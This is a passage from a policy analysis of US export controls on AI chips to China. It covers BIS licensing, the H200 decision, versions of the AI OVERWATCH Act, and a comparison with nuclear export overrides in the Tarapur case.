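4. A department that objects to the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a group of assistant secretaries, which votes within eleven days.
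5. The losing side has five more days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, where the cabinet secretaries themselves vote, again within eleven days.
6. A secretary who loses there has five days to appeal to the President.

These deadlines add up to ninety days, the order's limit for settling a case or sending it to the President. Time that BIS spends waiting for certain things, such as an applicant's answers, doesn't count toward the limit, so a case can take much longer.

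For most goods, the chair of the Operating Committee does not have to follow the majority, and could approve a chip sale even if State, Defense and Energy all opposed it. Any of the three could then appeal, and at the next two levels they could outvote Commerce three to one. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) voted 44–0 for H.R. 7962, a bill on reviewing the process for settling these disputes between agencies.

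BIS tells a company why it intends to refuse a licence, and the company can respond and then appeal to the under secretary. The public learns none of this because the 2018 Act keeps licence applications confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Congressional committees can ask for the information but may publish it only if they determine that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The Act also exempts licensing from the law under which people usually challenge agency decisions in court.

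| | Nuclear exports under Section 126 | AI chip exports through BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission, after a favourable executive branch judgment; the President can override a refusal | BIS, with State, Defense and Energy; disputes can rise to the President |
| By what test | Criteria in the statute; for an override, serious harm to non-proliferation aims or danger to American security | Broad national security and foreign policy aims in the statute; the detailed policy is in regulations that the administration can rewrite |
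| Public reasons | The Commission publishes opinions, votes and dissents; the President explains an override to Congress | None for individual licences |
| What Congress can do | Vote within sixty days, though its concurrent resolution is probably unenforceable | Request documents, hold hearings or pass a new law; it has no set period to review a chip licence for China |

### The H200 decision

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, and that the United States would receive 25 per cent. He said he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, and that other American chipmakers would get the same terms. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the Rubin chips due to follow them.

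American export rules rate a chip mainly by its "total processing performance". This is how many trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. BIS required a licence to export data-centre chips that scored 4,800 or more, and its stated policy was to presume that it would deny licences for China.

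In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that scored below 21,000 and stayed under a limit on memory speed. The H200 meets both conditions, but Blackwell's main data-centre chips do not. The exporter had to show that American customers had enough supply, that the order would not take factory capacity away from them, and that the buyer would keep out military users and unauthorized remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. For any one product, an exporter could send China at most half as much computing power as it had sold to American customers.

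Some of this came from the GAIN AI Act, a bill Congress had just dropped that would have given American customers the first chance to buy advanced chips. The Senate had passed it, but negotiators left it out of that year's defense bill, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, later said that the January rule had incorporated its core principles.

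The payment had to avoid two legal prohibitions. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. Critics had raised both objections after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from weaker chips sold to China. For the H200, Trump instead put a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. The H200 is made in Taiwan, and the January rule requires each shipment for China to pass through an American laboratory, so the government collects its share as an import duty when the chips arrive.

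### The case for and against selling

Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that a ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Chinese developers would write their software for Huawei's chips, and Huawei could use the revenue to improve them. They argued that selling an older American chip would keep those developers tied to American technology and help pay for Nvidia's research, while the best chips stayed in the United States.

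Opponents thought the H200 was far too powerful to sell to China. The Institute for Progress estimated that it was about six times as powerful as the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could previously buy. Representative Rick Crawford, who chairs the House intelligence committee, wanted to "starve China of the compute they need to compete", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's release *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025). In the same release, Oren Cass of the conservative think tank American Compass warned against selling off the American lead for short-term profit.

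The case for selling American chips to China depends heavily on whether they would replace Chinese chips or add to them. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, each imported H200 adds to China's computing power, and Huawei loses little. The case is stronger if Huawei has unsold chips, or if sales would persuade Beijing to spend less on its own chip industry. The published justification for the decision established neither point. Congress evidently noticed the omission, because the bills it has considered since would require an official assessment of whether China would "cease or reduce" its own production if it could buy American designs.

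The evidence that officials objected comes mostly from the press. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had advised Trump against selling China a Blackwell chip. The Blackwell chip was more powerful than the H200, so their advice does not show that they opposed the later decision to allow H200 sales. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the State Department was holding up H200 licences because it wanted tougher conditions. This is closer to a documented objection, but it concerned the terms of sales Trump had already approved. Neither report is comparable to a published refusal with reasons, like the Commission's order of May 1980.

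### Policy made from above

Carter acted only after the Commission had referred particular applications to him. Trump announced the policy first, BIS rewrote its rule to match, and companies then applied for licences under the new rule. As far as the public record shows, Trump did not reverse a decision on any H200 application.

Carter could not change the criteria the Commission applied to the Tarapur fuel, because they were in a statute. He could set them aside for seven named applications, but only by making a formal determination and waiting for Congress. The presumption against the H200 was in a regulation, which the administration could change without notice or a vote. Trump also did not have to find that refusing the chips would harm American security. Carter's order left the criteria in force for the next buyer, while the January rule applied to every later application for a comparable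 chip.

The order of events also affects what a dissenting official can do. Under the old rule, a Defense Department analyst who opposed an H200 sale had official policy on their side. Since January 2026, that analyst has had to argue against a sale that the President has endorsed in principle, and the President has the final say in the dispute. Officials can still press for conditions or object to a particular buyer, as the State Department apparently did.

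### What the November 2026 disclosure revealed

For most of 2026 the public did not know how many chips BIS had approved. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing information on Nvidia and AMD, citing his authority under the 2018 Act. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter.

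The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The listing restricts a company's business with the Pentagon but does not by itself bar it from buying American chips. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales.

The totals cover two companies' applications for AI chips in general, not just H200s. Some applications for the other 2.5 million chips may have been pending or withdrawn rather than refused by BIS. Licensed chips were also not necessarily delivered. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence. Mast is a leading opponent of the sales, and his summary picked out the most damaging details.

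Even so, it was the fullest public account of chip licensing under the 2018 Act, and it came from a committee chairman who disagreed with the policy. If a supporter of the sales had held the post, the figures might have stayed secret. Senators had the Commission's reasons and the State Department's reply before they voted on the Tarapur fuel. With the H200, Congress got totals and some names after BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips, and the committee's announcement did not explain any of the approvals.

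Secrecy protects the prices, customers and technical details that an application can contain and that a competitor would like to see. Companies may also be less frank with BIS if they expect publication. Neither concern requires the government to hide the total number of chips it has approved for a country, or its general reasons.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (H.R. 6875) in the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025, ten days after Trump's announcement. The bill would make BIS report to Congress before approving sales of advanced data-centre chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Mast modelled it on the review of foreign arms sales, which Congress has carried out since 1976.

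At least thirty days before approving a licence, BIS would send a copy of the application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. It would name the end user and the number of chips, include its analysis, and certify that:

- enforceable safeguards would prevent the end user from supporting the buyer country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities
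- the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans
- the sale would not harm the American lead over that country in total installed computing power.

The last of these would be difficult to certify honestly for a large order. Every chip China installs adds to its total, so on a strict reading almost any sale narrows the lead. An under secretary who wanted to approve the sale could argue that one order makes no meaningful difference. Because the bill gives no threshold, that official would have a good deal of discretion.

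If Congress enacted a joint resolution against the export within the thirty days, BIS could not issue the licence. The bill includes a fast track so that opponents could get a vote. The Senate would use its arms-sale procedure, which lets members force a resolution out of committee and limits debate. The House would give a resolution priority only once a committee had reported it, so a committee that opposed the resolution could still hold it until the thirty days ended.

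Thirty days is also very short for a measure that the President can veto. If he took his full ten days to veto it, both houses would have to pass it by about the eighteenth day to leave any time for an override vote. In 1980, because of recesses, the Senate voted 97 days after Carter sent his order. Under the arms-sale model, Congress has never stopped a sale by enacting a joint resolution. In 2019, Trump vetoed several such resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him.

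Two other provisions of the bill would have more immediate effects. One would cancel existing licences for the listed countries, and the other would require BIS to deny all new ones until two weeks after the administration sends Congress a national security strategy on chip exports.

### How the text changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026, a week after the H200 rule came out. Democrats supported it after an amendment added a two-year ban on selling the chips to China and other adversaries, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026). In its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), the committee presented the bill as writing important parts of the H200 rule into law, although the bill was meant to restrain the sales.

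Banks introduced a Senate version, S. 4456, in April 2026, with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides chips into two groups. BIS would have to refuse any licence for a "restricted" chip, mainly one that scores 21,000 or more, the same threshold as in the January rule. Restricted chips also include any first marketed after 1 January 2026 that exceed much lower limits. This would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip for China just below the threshold, as it had done under earlier export rules.

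For chips like the H200, the Senate text keeps the certifications but makes them stricter. BIS would have to certify that the government has no information indicating that the end user supports, or will support, a listed country's military. BIS probably could not certify this for Alibaba or Tencent while the Pentagon lists them as military companies. But the Senate text omits the joint resolution. Congress would get thirty days' notice, or sixty for most summer submissions, and would then have to pass an ordinary bill to block the export.

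In June Mast offered much of the same text as an amendment to the House defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would restore the joint resolution but not its fast track. That adds little, because Congress can always pass a law against an export if its leaders make time for a vote. The amendment would also let a resolution disclose only the quantity and type of chips and the buyer.

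| | H.R. 6875 as introduced, December 2025 | S. 4456, April 2026 | Mast's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful chips | Same review as other covered chips | BIS must refuse | BIS must refuse |
| H200-class chips | Certifications and thirty-day wait | Stricter certifications; thirty-day wait, sixty in summer | Same as S. 4456 |
| Joint resolution to block a licence | Yes, with a fast track | No | Yes, without a fast track |
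| Existing licences | Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled |

BIS would keep its licensing authority under all of these texts. The under secretary who approves the licence, and who answers to the President, would also sign the certifications, so an administration determined to sell could probably certify most sales. But it would have to put its reasons in writing, and members of Congress could compare those reasons with what the intelligence agencies had told them.

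### The defense bill in December 2026

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so members attach measures to it that might not pass alone. Senator Jim Banks' office announced in July that the Senate version included his AI OVERWATCH Act (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The bill would ban exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that exports would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing controls or give unauthorized parties remote access. Those conditions closely follow the January rule.

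The provision was still some way from becoming law. It was in a manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by the bill's leaders, and Democrats had just voted against starting debate on the bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. As late as mid-October, the full House had passed its defense authorization bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) still described the manager's amendment as proposed.

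By then a scandal had given the bills new force. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted to an affair, reportedly with an executive whom the government suspected of spying for China. Mast called the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, to a hearing, and Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina called Lutnick to another. On 3 December Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, drawing partly on Bloomberg, reported that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three bills:

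- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months and give Congress thirty days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also deal with Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track the location or inventory of advanced chips abroad, to catch smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give their governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

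As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the combined defense bill, and its leaders were expected to release the text within days. The wording on Congress's thirty-day period matters most, because the earlier versions differ on whether Congress can use a joint resolution and whether anyone can force a vote on it.

By mid-July 2026 the administration had not publicly stated its views on the three bills, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The White House had supported Nvidia's successful effort to remove the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and in January 2026 Sacks agreed on social media with a post attacking Mast's bill. Banks presents his bill as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy", which makes the bill easier for Trump to accept.

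Trump would also find this bill awkward to veto. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, pointed out in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump wants the military spending and Iran war funding that come with it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 per cent, and expected Trump to get concessions in return.

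## Whether an independent AI export licensor could withstand the President

An independent licensor of AI exports could survive a hostile President in three senses. It could continue to exist and keep its legal powers. Its refusals could stand, keeping the goods in the United States. Or the President could overrule it, but only publicly and with political damage to himself.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has existed since 1975, so it passes the least demanding of these tests, but survival alone may not be worth much. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* argues that the White House has gradually reduced the agency's independence through the executive orders of 2025. Carter overrode the Commission's refusal of the Tarapur fuel, although half the fuel never left the country. He had to explain himself to Congress, make promises about later shipments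 and fight for votes in the Senate, so overriding the Commission certainly caused him public political trouble.

### Proposals for an independent AI regulator

People have been proposing a dedicated American AI agency since 2017, according to the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*. The usual model was the Food and Drug Administration. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, senators and witnesses also cited the NRC as a model. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* reported this and called the plan for an AI agency "a terrible idea".

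Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for AI legislation. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* describes an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models and could audit them. The framework treats export controls separately, as a tool for Congress to use against foreign competitors. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed turning the US AI Safety Institute into an independent regulatory agency to control the development of dangerous AI systems.

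The Trump administration considered an independent AI regulator in 2026. In July, Claims Journal (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body to vet the safety of AI models. The body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, much as the industry-funded regulator of brokerage firms does. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan for testing models that week.

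Two bills from the same month would also regulate AI developers. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The other would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

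None of these plans clearly takes chip exports away from BIS, so an independent export licensor is still hypothetical. Opponents of chip sales to China have mostly tried to give Congress a say in BIS's decisions instead.

Nuclear trade, unlike chip trade, also requires a framework agreement between the two governments before significant exports can begin, and that agreement must meet conditions set by statute (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, 2026). A similar agreement for chips could set terms for inspection, resale and remote access once for each country, and a licensor could then check individual sales against it. The closest provision in the AI OVERWATCH Act applies company by company. It would let approved American cloud providers send chips to most countries without certain licences if they kept ownership and control of the chips, according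 to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026).

Congress has moved export licensing between agencies before. In its defense bill for 1999, it reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department, out of concern about technology reaching China. But both departments answer to the President, and creating an independent agency would be a much larger step. The prospects for binding AI laws looked poor in September 2026, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that AI executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump that month.

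### The argument from Tarapur

The Tarapur case suggests a short argument about any such licensor:

1. Presidents will sometimes rank foreign policy above the licensing criteria.
2. When they do, the law will let them prevail.
3. Independence therefore produces delay, written reasons and publicity, but not a veto.

Two orders by one President for one power station are weak evidence for the first premise. The 1963 agreement was unusual, and no President has used the override for a particular export since 1980. Other nuclear deals add a little support. George W. Bush had the safeguards condition changed for India because he wanted a partnership with it. In the summer of 2026, members of Congress criticized Trump's nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia for abandoning longstanding conditions for American cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi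 Nuclear Cooperation Deal*.

Chip policy supports the premise more directly. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It reversed the ban a few months later, and in December it allowed the much more powerful H200. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, writes that the administration was treating chip restrictions as "a flexible instrument of trade policy". No independent body had a say in these decisions, so none was overruled, but they make it hard to believe that a President would always defer to one.

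How often a President would want to override a refusal matters as much as whether he ever would. Around 1980, the NRC referred fewer than one in a hundred export applications to the President, but chip sales would probably produce a higher proportion of disputes. A strict licensor would refuse large orders from Chinese technology companies, and a President might want to offer Beijing those same sales in a trade negotiation.

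The second premise is a prediction about what Congress will write into law. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the President controls exports under statutes that Congress has passed, so Congress could make a licensor's refusals final. But the President would have to sign that law unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override his veto, and members might not want a few commissioners to be able to block an export that the President considered vital to security. Even if the law gave the President no power to overturn refusals, he could still get around them if he could dismiss the commissioners who voted no.

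A President could override a licensor modelled on Section 126 by blocking exports it wanted to approve, as well as by authorising exports it had refused. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models to keep foreign nationals from using them, and the company temporarily disabled the models for all users. Anthropic called the controls excessive, according to Claims Journal. Even if an independent licensor had agreed with the company, it could not have approved the exports under Section 126, because a licence requires a favourable judgment from the executive branch.

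### What delay, reasons and publicity are worth

Voters can hold the President responsible for foreign policy but cannot remove a commissioner, which is a good reason not to give an AI export licensor a veto. A licensor without a veto could still help voters, because they can judge a decision only if they know about it. If the licensor published a refusal and the President signed an order overriding it, voters would know who approved the export and why. They never learned this about individual H200 sales.

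The quality of a licensor's reasons depends on what it knows. A chip licensor would depend on the executive branch for intelligence even more than the NRC did, because the main question about a Chinese buyer is whether it helps the Chinese military, and much of the evidence would be secret. A President could answer a refusal by saying that he had seen intelligence the commissioners had not. Congress could reduce this problem by giving the licensor a right to intelligence assessments. S. 4456, the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, would do something similar for Congress itself by requiring BIS to send the committees a technical assessment of each sale's effect on American leadership in AI, along with any alternative assessment from the Director of National Intelligence.

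Commissioners who expect the President to override them, as they did in 1980, may also refuse an export too readily, while commissioners the President can dismiss may look for a reason to approve it. In both cases, their published opinion would be a less reliable guide to the export's merits. The best protections are probably precise criteria and a duty to publish dissents, which make strained reasoning easier to recognize.

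Delaying an export matters more for chips than it did for uranium. Fuel that reached Tarapur a year late would have worked as well as fuel that arrived on time. A chip loses much of its value as newer generations come out, and Blackwell chips had already overtaken the H200 when Trump approved it for China. Holding up such a chip for six months denies the buyer part of its benefit, even if the President eventually approves the sale. Delay would give the licensor some power beyond its formal authority, but it would also give exporters a strong reason to lobby for short deadlines.

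### Where chips differ from reactor fuel

Tarapur needed new fuel regularly, so each shipment gave Washington another chance to reconsider. Reagan could undo half of Carter's override by not sending the second load, and Muskie's promises about that load would have meant little if the whole order had gone at once. A chip, however, needs no further American licence to keep running after delivery, so a chip override would need staged deliveries to create the same opportunity.

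The kind of tracking that the Chip Security Act would require could give some control over chips after delivery. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Tracking can show that a chip has moved, but it is much less useful for finding out what a customer is doing with a chip that has stayed where it should be.

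India also had leverage because Tarapur's used fuel contained plutonium. Worn-out chips contain nothing comparable, although a company that trains a model on imported chips still has the model after the chips are gone. Inspectors can count used fuel rods and governments can negotiate their return, but there is no practical way to recover a model that its owner can copy.

India could turn to other suppliers, which seriously weakened the case for refusing it fuel. China's alternatives are more limited. Chris McGuire, a former US official, estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in early 2026 and expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) cites the estimate in support of the bill. Khawam adds that the January rule's cap on sales would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips,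 roughly twice what its factories were expected to make in 2026.

On these figures, a refusal that stood would considerably reduce China's computing power, while a refusal of the Tarapur fuel might only have changed the supplier, so more is at stake in an override of an AI chip refusal. But the Chinese government has itself restricted purchases, telling large technology companies to pause their H200 orders after Trump approved the chip. Some analysts think it was bargaining for better terms or better chips. Others may think it was protecting Huawei, and both could be true. India, by contrast, wanted the American fuel throughout 1980.

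The seller also has far more influence today. The State Department made the case for the Tarapur fuel mainly on diplomatic grounds, whereas Nvidia has a large business to defend. It made $2.4 billion in one recent quarter from sales of less advanced chips to China, according to Faisal. Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act, which had supporters in both parties, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

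A licensor would hear from rich companies on both sides. AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling the chips to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". However, the government's 25 per cent tariff gives the Treasury a financial interest in approval that it did not have in the Tarapur case. If an override requires a finding about national security, the law should explicitly exclude revenue from that finding.

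### Criteria that nobody can verify

The most damaging difference may be that a chip licensor's findings would be harder to establish. Inspectors at Tarapur could usually tell whether material was missing, but a chip licensor would have to judge whether a Chinese cloud company will let a military customer use its machines, perhaps through a subsidiary and over the internet.

Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found "significant verification challenges" in the January rule, because buyers can redirect chips after the chips reach China. Smuggling makes verification even harder. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules.

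An independent licensor that took seriously the certification on military use in S. 4456 would have to refuse nearly every large Chinese order. McGuire would welcome that result because he thinks no policy can permit such sales and still protect American security.

The NRC could treat Tarapur as an exception because it licensed almost everything else. If a chip licensor refused most of the applications that mattered, a President who wanted the sales would have to override it each time. Overrides would become the normal way to get a licence, and each would attract less attention than the last, even when the licensor's refusal had been unanimous.

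The number of sales would add to this, because a President would not want to write a separate explanation for every buyer and would probably sign one order for a whole class of chips. To keep overrides politically difficult, Congress would have to limit each order to a named buyer and a stated quantity, and set criteria that a trustworthy buyer could meet.

### One application under four designs

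Suppose an American company applies to sell 40,000 data-centre chips to a Chinese cloud provider. The chip, which the company first marketed in mid-2026, is less powerful than an H200, but it scores 12,000 on the processing measure in American export rules, well above the 4,800 at which a licence is required. An independent five-member licensor votes 4–1 to refuse because it cannot find that the buyer will keep military users out. The President has promised the sale to Beijing as part of a trade agreement.

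Under an override with public reasons, the President signs an order stating that a refusal would seriously harm American security, and publishes an explanation. The company can ship immediately. Congress can pass a law against the sale, but nothing guarantees a vote, and the chips may arrive before a committee holds a hearing. Opponents could ask a court to stop the export if the President had skipped a required step, but they would have little chance of persuading judges that he was wrong about security.

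This design constrains the President least, because he needs nobody else's agreement and risks only criticism. It is still more demanding than the present system.

Under an **override subject to a joint resolution of disapproval**, the President signs the same order, but the chips can't be exported for thirty days and members of Congress can force a vote. Suppose the House disapproves by 300–130 and the Senate by 58–42, and the President vetoes the resolution. The House has more than the 287 votes it needs to override the veto, but the Senate is nine short of the 67 it needs, so the export goes ahead.

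If every member votes, a President can win under this design with 34 senators or 146 representatives. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under the similar procedure for arms sales, according to Khawam, and none has blocked a sale. Congress mainly influences arms sales earlier, when the State Department informally shows the committees a proposed sale, typically for 20 to 40 days. The department usually waits if a senior member places a "hold" on the sale, but a hold has no legal force, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite one.

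Khawam doubts that an administration opposed to the AI OVERWATCH Act would cooperate in this way. He also thinks thirty days is too short for Congress to evaluate a complicated transaction. An independent licensor would help with the short deadline, because it would already have studied the buyer and published its objections when the thirty days began. The Senate had that advantage when it considered the Tarapur fuel exports in 1980.

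**Export only after Congress approves.** Under this rule, the President's order has no effect until both houses pass a joint resolution in favour of the sale. With the votes above, the House would reject the resolution and the chips would stay in the United States. They would also stay if neither house voted. The President's veto would not help him, because he needs the resolution to pass.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025*, which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced that August, would prohibit the export of an advanced AI chip to China unless the Secretary of Commerce had approved it and Congress had enacted a joint resolution. Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii proposed the same approval requirement in an amendment that year. Rep. Ami Bera's office, in *Rep. Bera Introduces Legislation to Require Congressional Approval*, describes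 Krishnamoorthi's requirement as explicit consent from both branches to each transaction. Members worried about Saudi Arabia have proposed a similar rule for nuclear cooperation agreements, according to Lawfare's *Civil Nuclear Cooperation Through 123 Agreements*.

The Secretary and Congress must both consent. If Congress replaced the Secretary with an independent licensor and changed nothing else, the licensor's refusal would end the matter before Congress voted. A President could get around the refusal only by replacing the licensor's commissioners or obtaining a new law. The example assumes a less strict version, in which a presidential order can replace the licensor's approval but not Congress's.

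This power would take up Congress's time, because it would have to vote on every sale, including those that the licensor had approved and nobody opposed. Under the Senate's ordinary rules, 41 senators could prevent a vote, and a committee chairman in either house could decline to take up the resolution. The export would then fail without anyone having to give a reason. A guaranteed vote would prevent this, and Congress could save time by requiring its approval only for sales the licensor had refused.

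**The statute bans the export and allows no waiver.** The invented chip would be "restricted" under S. 4456 because its maker first marketed it after 1 January 2026 and it scores more than 4,800. An H200 would not be restricted. The licensor has to refuse the invented chip, and the President cannot authorize the sale by order, so he would need a new law to allow it.

The bill gives the President no emergency waiver for restricted chips, although he would have one for an arms sale. Khawam finds the omission defensible, since he can think of no plausible emergency that would require sending advanced chips to China. He worries more that a ban would outlast the reasons for it, because Congress is slow to repeal laws. He would prefer a review of each sale, which can adapt to circumstances, provided the administration accepts congressional oversight as legitimate.

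A ban can also let officials change its terms, or it can expire. Under the Senate bill, officials could start changing the technical thresholds two years after the administration sends Congress a national AI strategy. They would have to consult Congress, find that the change would not harm national security, and win a majority of the interagency committee that handles licensing disputes, whose members all work for the President. If Congress enacts the defense bill's 18-month ban in December 2026, the ban could end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office.

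| Design | Can the President's order release the chips? | Who can stop the export? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override with public reasons | Yes, at once | Congress, by a new law that would probably need two-thirds of both houses | Criticism of the President; chips may leave before Congress can respond |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | Yes, after thirty days | Two-thirds of both houses, after a veto | The President must defend the sale and hold a third of one house |
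| Approval by Congress | No | A majority against, or no vote, in either house | Votes on individual sales; harmless exports can stall |
| Ban with no waiver | No | The ban stops it; only a new law can permit it | No exceptions if circumstances change |

The licensor's independence matters most in the two middle designs, where members of Congress vote and need an assessment that the President's own officials did not write. It matters very little under a ban, because BIS could compare a chip's score with the threshold in the statute as well as an independent commission could. The remaining arguments would be about who sets the threshold.
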